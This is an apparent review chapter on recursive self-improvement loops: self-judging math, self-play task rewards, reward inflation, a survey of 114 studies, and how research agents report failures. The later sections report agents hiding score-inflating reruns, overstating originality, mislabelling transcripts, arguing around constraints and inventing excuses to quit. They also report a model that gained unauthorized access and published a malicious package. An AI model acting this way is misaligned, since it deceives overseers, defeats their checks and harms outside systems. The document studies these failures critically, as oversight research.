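In the simplest case, answers are right or wrong and the loop keeps the ones the judge accepts. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers to a question that are right, and let TPR and FPR now be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The gain is

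*a* · TPR / (*a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR) − *a*.

Keeping only the answers a judge accepts raises the share that are right whenever the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate (TPR) than wrong ones (FPR), provided the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A loop can therefore gain from its own judgements even when the model is less reliable at judging than at doing the task, contrary to a common claim. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are correct 78% of the time, but 95% of the answers it accepts are right. A judge that accepted everything would be correct 90% of the time but would improve nothing.

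The judge must distinguish between answers to the same question, which many of the probes and trained forecasters in earlier sections could hardly do. A judge that predicts only which questions are hard can help choose which questions to work on, but it gives every answer to a question the same score, so reweighting the answers by score has no effect.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged them. On trivia, filtering answers by these judgments raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Recognizing a correct trivia answer seems to take much the same knowledge as producing it. Sudoku solutions are easy to check, but this helps only a model that can do the checking. On small puzzles, filtering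 raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 9% to 26% but did not improve the 7-billion-parameter version.

Repeating the process soon stopped working. On arithmetic word problems, the gap in four Qwen-1.5 models fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the judge rejected rare correct answers. Two of the models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because training taught them the required answer format.

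A model can also judge its answers by majority vote, as in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which finds a positive gap on three sets of test questions. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and training on the majority answer would reinforce the mistake.

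Later work suggests that the strongest models gain least from judging themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured the gain from judging as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. This gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the solver's, which is the shared bias that λ describes.

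The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Song and colleagues tested older models, which had not yet learned to check themselves. This could explain why they found that the gap, relative to the room for improvement, grew with the computation used to train a model.

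The gap also changes as a model learns. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a true statement before they could produce the answer, and they kept the ability to recognize it longer than the ability to produce it when later trained on unrelated facts. When the researchers replaced a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A loop that updates a model and then uses it as a judge could therefore approve outdated answers.

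A model that can't improve by rereading its answers may still improve by checking them in a different way. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can find its earlier errors without any change to its weights. It can compare several attempts that disagree, focus on one claim, look up a source or follow a human-written checklist. Much of the benefit comes from new evidence, so it depends on what the loop lets the model see and do when it checks its answers.

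### The argument for an introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that a loop needs much more than a useful judge. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, they conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it can simulate and evaluate its own operation. They call this the introspection threshold. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design for a self-reproducing machine called for the machine to contain a description of itself.

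The proof concerns a system that can write anything into any part of its own code and works out each edit itself. Such a system must be able to make an empty edit, which leaves the code unchanged. Zhang and colleagues reason that it must then be able to output its entire code. A finite program can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so it needs a compressed description and some machinery to expand it. They assume that nobody supplies the code from outside, so the system must contain both.

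A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with the necessary self-reference exist. For suitable procedures, there is a program ω that behaves exactly like the program

*M*(*V*(*f*_T(ω))).

Here *f*_T simulates ω for at most *T* steps, *V* evaluates what happened and *M* modifies the code.

The assumptions exclude most practical ways of improving a system. An agent that changes one line of a file in place doesn't have to output the rest of its code, so an empty edit doesn't require a complete self-description. An agent can also read its code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system supplied with its own code needs no internal description, but they say such a system isn't autonomous. The threshold would therefore separate self-contained systems from assisted ones, and an assisted system might still keep improving. A system can also make useful changes to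 its prompts, tools or training data without being able to rewrite every part of itself.

Even a complete self-description would not be enough for a system to predict which tasks it will fail. A short program can print its own code without containing any information about its mistakes. In the formal construction, the system gets information about its behaviour by simulating itself and evaluating the result. An ordinary improvement loop does much the same when it runs a copy of an agent on a test task.

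Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it performs above a given level, so no judge can be perfect for all possible changes. But a loop needs only a good enough estimate for each change it considers, on a limited set of tasks and within a time limit. The researchers avoid the problem similarly, by limiting the simulation to *T* steps. They acknowledge that their theorems don't show where current language models stand relative to the threshold, or that a system above it would improve.

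One of their conclusions does apply to practical loops. A system that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its judge, so no safeguard within that code is guaranteed to last. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that if the judge changes between rounds, the scores are no longer on the same scale and may rise only because the judge has become more lenient. Developers therefore need a fixed reference that the loop can't edit.

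### Measuring failures instead of predicting them

An improvement loop doesn't have to predict failures it can observe. It can attempt a programming task and run the tests, or give a mathematical proof to a program that checks every step. In the example with 1,000 tasks, attempting each task once would reveal all 300 failures if the system always gets the same result on the same task.

Forecasts would then be useful only for reducing the number of attempts needed to find failures. Finding 122 failures takes about 407 attempts if tasks are chosen at random, but 300 if they are chosen using forecasts with an AUROC of 0.62, which saves about 107. With an AUROC of 0.85, forecasts save 360 of 660 attempts. The saving matters little if an attempt takes a minute, but a great deal if it takes a day or might do irreversible damage.

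*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that improvement loops use from strongest, formal proof checkers, to weakest, a model's unaided self-assessment. It found that systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement, and that nearly all new systems for revising a model's answers during use rely on an outside signal. The link between signal strength and improvement is a qualitative judgement rather than a statistical result. Improvement is also easier to demonstrate where outcomes are easy to check, which may explain part of the pattern.

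Outside checks don't remove every error described above. Test results on a limited number of tasks are noisy, so picking the best of many candidates still inflates the apparent gain. A program also checks only the property someone wrote into it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted only changes that passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. The robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. One test counted a reach as successful if the robot came within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

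If the model writes the tests itself, they may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure. For example, a model that has misread a specification can write incorrect code that passes its own tests, and the loop will record a success. Developers can catch this by having someone else write some of the tests from the original specification.

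## Experiments with self-improving systems and a survey of 114 studies

Builders of improvement loops commonly avoid inaccurate forecasts by letting a model attempt each task several times and counting the successes, rather than asking it which tasks it will fail. The count measures how hard a task is for the model, but not whether working on that task would help. Loops have failed more seriously when a model judged its own answers, because rewarding whatever the judge accepts can teach the model to make mistakes that the judge misses.

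### Choosing tasks by solve rate

In self-play, one copy of a model (the proposer) writes tasks and another (the solver) attempts them, usually with a program to check the answers. The solver then learns by comparing its attempts at the same task. In one common method, the weight of each attempt in training is

(reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, and the solver learns nothing from the task.

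Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, therefore filtered out such tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn written planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make, into mathematical models and code. The solver attempted each new problem eight times, and the system dropped the problems it solved in none or all of the eight. A task with a true solve rate of *p* passes this filter with probability

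1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

The filter has a 99% chance of keeping a task the solver gets right half the time, 57% for one it gets right one time in ten, and 8% for one it gets right one time in a hundred. This concentrates training on tasks the solver can learn from, but it discards most of the tasks the system is worst at, so the remaining tasks are a poor guide to the system's weaknesses.

The results of self-play may show the same bias. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared two models trained by self-play with their original versions. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each. With many attempts, the original versions did slightly better, although the difference was not significant. Self-play seems to have made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

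Other loops reward the proposer for writing tasks of medium difficulty. A system called R-Zero uses the reward

1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|,

which is 1 for a task the solver gets right half the time, 0.2 for a solve rate of 10% or 90%, and 0 for a task it always or never solves. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, another self-play system, instead uses 1 − *p* for any task the solver gets right sometimes but not always, so it favours the hardest tasks that are still solvable. When Chae and colleagues put R-Zero's reward into the Absolute Zero Reasoner, final accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of the system. The drop could be partly due to chance. In *CompassPlay* (2026), three runs of the Absolute Zero Reasoner that differed only in their random seed had average scores with a standard deviation of about one point.

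A solve rate of 50% can also come from a bad task. If a question has two defensible readings and the solver chooses each half the time, the proposer earns the full reward for a question from which the solver learns nothing. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (*Skill Self-Play*, 2026) say that proposers trained on R-Zero's reward often learn to produce ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only seem difficult. They don't say how often this happens, but they report that self-play without their added guidance failed to produce valid logic puzzles.

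The system gives the reward only for tasks that pass several checks. One check requires the solver's most common answer to match the proposer's reference answer, which removes many tasks with a faulty reference. It also discards as invalid any sound task on which the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer. A model's confidence and consistency don't reveal such mistakes.

### Equal difficulty, different value

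Two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills, so training on one may help much more than training on the other. *CompassPlay* estimates the difference from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how each of the model's parameters should change to make a given solution more likely. The method computes one gradient, *g*, for a verified solution to the proposed task and another, *g*_ref, for solutions to a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them,

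*g* · *g*_ref / (|*g*| |*g*_ref|),

which is 1 when training on the task would move the model in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, and 0 when the two directions are unrelated.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter coding model that trained only on programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The table gives average accuracy on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks. The first column comes from a single run, and each of the others comes from three runs.

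| | No reward for the proposer | Reward for difficulty | *CompassPlay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Mathematics | 48.0% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

*CompassPlay* beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics result is less certain because the three *CompassPlay* runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Rewarding difficulty did no better on mathematics than giving the proposer no reward, which suggests that a task's solve rate is a poor guide to whether the task will help with a different subject.

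The researchers set mathematics as the skill to improve by choosing the reference problems, and the method then found programming tasks that served that purpose. The loop did not identify its weakness in mathematics on its own. A separate experiment on theorem proving had no outside reference, so it used the model's own proof of an earlier theorem, which the proposer could see. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

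### When the loop diagnoses its own failures

A solve rate shows that a task fails but not why. The robotics loop from the previous section relied on a model's stated diagnosis to find the causes of failures. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes the loop's 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen, where the main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

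A testing program maintained by people judged each step the robot took, which showed where it failed. For each group of failures, a coding agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and later on GPT-6 Astra, received the records, the program's verdict and camera images. The agent worked out what was missing and either rewrote one of the robot's skills or asked for a new model.

The agent diagnosed failures correctly when the evidence pointed to the right cause. The mustard and mayonnaise started outside the robot's view, but the testing program at first reported a different cause, and the agent tried to improve how the robot ranked the objects it could see. After people corrected the program to report that the target was not visible, the agent asked for a model that chooses where to look. It found and reported a bug in the planner it was given, and by round 16 the robot was searching for objects it couldn't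 see.

The agent never solved the top-shelf problem. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The agent tried to make up for this with geometric rules, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. One version passed every test in round 36, then stopped working as the robot's programs and viewpoints changed. A small vision-language model picked out the right shelf in all four recorded images that Wang tried, but a person had to suggest using that type of model because the agent kept requesting repairs to the existing one. The agent could see images of every failure and runs on the kind of model that can tell which shelf is on top, but it could give the robot that ability only by writing code.

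Long tasks also hid the later weaknesses. Wang shows that improving one step raises the success rate of the whole task by

P(reaching the step) × gain at the step × P(finishing after it).

Suppose a task has five steps, each of which works half the time once the robot reaches it. The task succeeds in 3% of runs. Raising the last step's success rate from 50% to 90% raises the task's to only 5.6%. Only one run in 16 reaches the last step, so tests that start from the beginning will rarely detect the improvement. The fridge task had about 15 steps. More than half of the runs failed at the first step, and nearly all the accepted changes were to perception, which comes first. An improved grasp won its comparisons on new scenes in round 118, but the robot completed no task in the next five rounds.

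The loop's record of its own failures was also wrong. For much of the experiment, the system mishandled some requests for new models and recorded them as failed attempts. The agent read this record, concluded that it had already made those requests, and did not repeat them. Wang's remedy is to record whether anyone tested an idea, so that an untested one doesn't count as a failure.

Wang nevertheless calls the agent a good diagnostician. When the agent declined to change a skill and explained why, it had often found a real fault in the testing system. Only people could repair that system, and they made 113 repairs, about two for every change the loop accepted. This was one long experiment without a control group, so it can't show how much better the loop would have done with a different agent. But the target task failed even though people maintained the tests and the agent did not grade its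 own work.

### When the loop judges its own answers

Self-improvement has a more direct problem when the model grades itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. It was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, using only its own verdicts. A hidden program checked its final answers against the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

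After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Three separate runs gave similar results. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The judge's pass rate then stopped drifting away from true accuracy, so the self-judged reward had caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only three points in the control, so this training could not have taught the model much in any case.

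Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it wrong answers from before and after a round of training. On a smaller set of questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the increase came from changes in the answers rather than a more lenient judge. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, and TPR and FPR are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

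gap = (1 − *a*) · FPR − *a* · (1 − TPR),

which can't exceed 1 − *a*. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. The largest possible gap was therefore about 0.80, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason, its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88 and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The headline result comes from a deliberately weakened model, but improvement loops also tend to work where accuracy is low. A proposer that seeks tasks with a 50% solve rate leaves room for a gap of up to 50 points if the model also grades its answers.

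Judges from other companies also accepted the model's wrong answers, although it had trained only against its own verdicts. The table gives the share that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

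The three judges in the last row unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training. If their errors were independent, their separate acceptance rates would predict 497. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from the judges' individual error rates, and a smaller part came from their tendency to accept the same wrong answers. Training the model to satisfy all three judges raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

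Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than adding judges. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one. Using a similar check as the training reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy still did not improve.

This remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them as a judge, compared with 20% as a solver that was not allowed to reason. In a programming experiment, writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. Even a judge that works independently will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the solver.

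The problem can appear without any training. In the programming experiment, the smaller judge chose among up to 16 programs for each problem. With a single program, its acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

### What 114 studies tested

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers would notice such a gap. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted by October 17, 2026 that mentioned "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. The search found 173 papers, 106 of them posted since the start of September. They removed surveys, proposals, purely theoretical work and papers that did not run and evaluate a loop of their own, which left 114 studies. The researchers described their own system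 as recursive self-improvement in 90 of these and mentioned the idea mainly as motivation in the other 24.

An AI assistant read each paper and proposed 30 codes for it, including what the loop changed and how the researchers tested the result. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. One of those studies later proved ineligible. The table's second column covers the studies in the sample that claimed recursive self-improvement.

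| | All 90 studies | 22 studies in the human-coded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks not used to select changes | 60% | 45% |
| Audited at least two runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |
| Presented a broader scope than they tested | 30% | 55% |

The 60% is probably too high. In the assistant's first coding of the whole sample, 66% of studies tested on unused tasks. That figure fell to 41% after the researchers tightened their rules and recoded the other papers, again with AI assistance, and nobody checked most of those codes individually. The human-coded sample is small, so its percentages are also uncertain, but there too, repeated runs are rarer than tests on unused tasks.

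In 20 of the 90 studies (22%), the development signal included the model's own judgement. The share rises to 38% when other learned judges are counted. In 14 studies, the system could change its own grader, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. The theory predicts shared errors and drifting scores under these conditions.

Only 26 of the 90 studies reported development and audit results in a form that allowed a comparison. In 22 of those 26, some gain on the development signal carried over only partly, or not at all, to the audit. This proportion isn't a failure rate, because some cases concern a baseline or a rejected version of the system, and researchers who notice a discrepancy have more reason to report both scores. In the other 64 studies, a reader couldn't tell whether there was a discrepancy.

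Publication bias probably makes the field look more successful than it is. Only one of the 90 studies reported that its loop did not produce the intended improvement, and six reported mixed results. Researchers may never write up loops that fail, and the survey covers only experiments described in papers. It also leaves out similar systems whose builders don't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Chen, Zhu and Zheng classified 20 well-known earlier works in the same way, nearly all from outside their search, and again found that repeated runs were much less common than tests of the final system.

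### Gains that held on outside tests

Several loops did produce real improvements. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on planning problems, none of them written by people. After 15 rounds, it averaged 82% on six outside benchmarks, compared with 60% for the standard Qwen3-8B assistant. Without training for the proposer, the average was 75%. The loop had the advantage of a reliable check, because an outside optimization program computed the right answer to every valid problem. Huang and colleagues, who also built checks into their loop, report gains of up to 43 points on tool use and 12 on logic puzzles.

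In the survey's cases, gains measured outside the self-improvement loop were often smaller than those measured inside it. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools, improved from 51% to 93% on the 60 tasks that guided its changes. It gained 10 and 13 points on two software-repair benchmarks not used in the process. The repairs are a different kind of task from the original 60, so the gap between the gains doesn't measure how much of the first gain was false, but the agent had clearly become better at its work.

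Gains on outside benchmarks can also shrink to almost nothing while the development score keeps improving. ECG-RSI, a system that interprets recordings of the heart's electrical activity, reduced its error rate on the cases used for feedback from 40% to 21% over three rounds. Its average score on seven outside benchmarks rose by 13 points in the first round, 3 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. A developer who looked only at the feedback cases would have had little reason to stop after the second round.

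Results look worse where the system graded itself. The internal checker of an agent called RSIAgent reportedly passed work that failed the official grading. In MASS, one model acted as worker, grader and optimizer. Outside AI judges, one of which had also written the practice tasks, rated it as improved, but it did not improve on two benchmarks where a program checked the results. The Red Queen Gödel Machine trained a system to write mathematical proofs, and a panel that included the system's own grader rated it above a version designed by people. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

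Luck also affected which candidates were selected. Researchers testing a system called Athanor evaluated 23 of their best candidates again, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

The distinctive claim of recursive self-improvement is that a system becomes better at improving itself. Of the 26 studies that made this claim, only four tested it by comparing an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure from the same starting point and with equal resources. In MetaRSI, the later procedure raised a system's score by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. A similar test of AIDE², an AI research agent, was inconclusive, with final scores of 0.780 and 0.782.

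Even an independent audit finds only the weaknesses it measures. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both a working agent and its own improvement procedure. Some of its benchmark tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks too, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A test of whether the code worked would not have revealed the problem.

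### A stricter rule for keeping changes

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule called REUSE for self-improvement loops that have to test every change on the same fixed set of tasks. Such a loop favours lucky candidates, and it can also overfit the test set because earlier scores shape later candidates.

REUSE hides the scores from the part of the system that proposes changes. That part receives only the rule's decision to accept or reject each candidate, and has to find weaknesses using separate development data. The rule counts the candidate's wins on the test tasks where its results differ from the current system's. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half. The rule accepts it only if that many wins would be very unlikely by chance.

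The threshold has to allow for everything the proposer could have learned from earlier decisions. Suppose the loop tests *K* candidates per round and has accepted *m* changes before round *t*. The accepted changes could have come in any of C(*t* − 1, *m*) combinations of rounds, with *K* possible winners each time, so there are C(*t* − 1, *m*) · *K*ᵐ possible histories. If α is the acceptable chance of making even one false promotion in the whole run, each comparison gets the share

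δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*m* + 1)(*m* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *m*) · *K*ᵐ⁺¹].

If α is 5%, each round has eight candidates and half of δ is assigned to the coin-toss test, a candidate whose results differ from the current system's on 100 tasks must win 67 of them in the first round. In round 100, after five accepted changes, it must win 94. On a test set of 2,000 tasks, the required net improvement rises from 1.7 points to 4.4, so a long run will reject many small but real improvements.

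In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and there were 30 runs for each of two test set sizes. Under other rules for accepting changes, including ones modelled on current self-improving systems, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements when checked on 50,000 new examples. With REUSE, all accepted changes passed this check, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

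Forest data is plentiful and every answer has a known label, so both the loop and the researchers could measure small changes precisely. An agent that takes hours on each task would produce far fewer results. The guarantee also assumes that the score measures the right thing. If the grader in Zhou's experiment had supplied the results, REUSE could have certified a higher pass rate while accuracy stayed at 20%.

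## What working agents tell their overseers about their failures

An agent that works on a project for days usually gives its overseer a written report rather than a probability of success. The report may cover hundreds of experiments that nobody has time to repeat, so the overseer learns about a failure only if the agent mentions it or someone checks the work. In 2026, two groups of researchers gave leading agents open-ended AI research projects and compared what the agents reported with what they had achieved. All the agents fell well short. They obscured this in their reports in one study, but mostly admitted it in the other.

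An agent's report may omit weaknesses that the agent doesn't know about, knows about but doesn't mention, or deliberately hides. Questioning the agent can reveal the weaknesses it knows about, but finding the others requires a test by someone else.

### Write-ups that obscured a failed project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. The new method had to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong existing technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the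 code, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only gains within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Owen puts Fable 5's figure at 2%, practically no improvement, in the full version of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

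Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method several chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

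This is the selection effect that occurs when improvement loops keep the best of many noisy scores. An overseer who knew how many runs there were could have corrected the score for it, but the models did not report the reruns.

The write-ups also exaggerated how original the methods were. They explained in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly untrue, so someone checking the text sentence by sentence might have found little to correct. To discover the problem, a reviewer would have had to remove each mechanism and see whether the score changed.

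Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, even though it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and said its main innovation was a change that had contributed little to its score. So the newer models performed better, but their reports were no more reliable. This was only one task, and another research problem might have given the models fewer ways to exaggerate.

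False reports of success do the most damage where success is rare. Suppose agents succeed on one project in ten and always report it when they do. If they also report success after half of their failures, only 18% of the reported successes are real. The share rises to 53% if they report success after one failure in ten. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which would take away much of the benefit of delegating it.

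### Papers that their own agents rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got more candid reports from a similar test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables expects. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for GPU time to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the results.

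The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the data-shift paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. Both reviewers criticized the writing, and neither thought the agent had answered the question.

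A subagent that saw only the paper and a review form judged each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. At the original deadline, both agents handed in their drafts with a note that their own verdict was "Weak Reject", and listed what they would do with more time. Their verdicts were still milder than the experts'.

The agents responded to repeated rejections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that harsher, better-calibrated reviews might have made the agents change course, but the agents' main problem seems to have been deciding what to do about the bad papers, rather than recognizing that they were bad.

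The agents' reviewers also identified many of the same faults as the human experts. In the data-shift project, the agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within the first 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the expert reviewer, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's final self-review had made nearly the same objection, that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove there is nothing to find. However, the self-reviews listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight.

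That claim of impossibility is another way a report can hide a weakness. The agent disclosed that its experiments had failed but attributed the failure to the problem instead of its own limited search. An improvement loop that relied on this explanation would record the problem as unsolvable and never try it again.

We can't tell from this study how well the AI reviewers recognized quality. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewing tool. It had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviews were much more negative.

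Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. The agents dropped their initial, more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a subagent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check such work, caught all five.

The researchers repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that concealed its reruns in Epoch AI's test. Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a number, and lucky reruns could help them do it, while the agents in this study had to satisfy a reviewer who read the whole paper. If that explanation is right, an overseer can infer little from a model's honest report on one project about what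 it will report on a project with a different incentive.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions using their own methods, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Some members of the core research team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the agents' own reviewers rejected the papers too, so bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts.

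### Ignorance, silence and deliberate hiding

The transcripts from Epoch AI's test show that Sol and Fable 5 knew about the reruns and did not report them properly, but they don't show why. Owen and Bye say the behaviour could reflect intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherence. A model can also write "this will inflate the score" during a long run and no longer have that sentence available when it writes its report days later. Kirgis and colleagues saw their agents lose track of instructions in this way, including limits on paper length.

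The evidence of deliberate hiding is clearer in simulations. In experiments Anthropic described in 2026, agents secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling is especially relevant to improvement loops, because many of them use a model's labels to decide what the next version learns. These scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic presents them as early warning signs rather than events from real use.

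A model can talk itself into a convenient conclusion, which is neither honest ignorance nor a deliberate lie. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of this "biased reasoning" in several Claude models. An AI classifier searched the models' training for cases where a model recognized a constraint but argued its way around it, and flagged about 2% to 4% of the attempts. In 42% of the cases flagged for Claude Mythos 5, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something, which was the most common form. In another 11%, it explained away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed test it couldn't understand as an unrelated glitch. A developer who read only the final report would think the test had failed because of a glitch and wouldn't know that the failure was unexplained.

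Overseers also can't treat every admission of failure as an accurate account of what the model is unable to do. In 19% of the flagged cases, Mythos 5 made up an excuse to give up, such as claiming, after reconsidering, that a task was impossible.

### A monitor that believed the explanation

Anthropic did this analysis because of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

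When Anthropic first described the incidents in July, it accepted that explanation and attributed the model's actions to a mistaken belief. It later regretted drawing firm conclusions about the model's beliefs from the model's statements alone. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system when they were shown the output of each command without the earlier context. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

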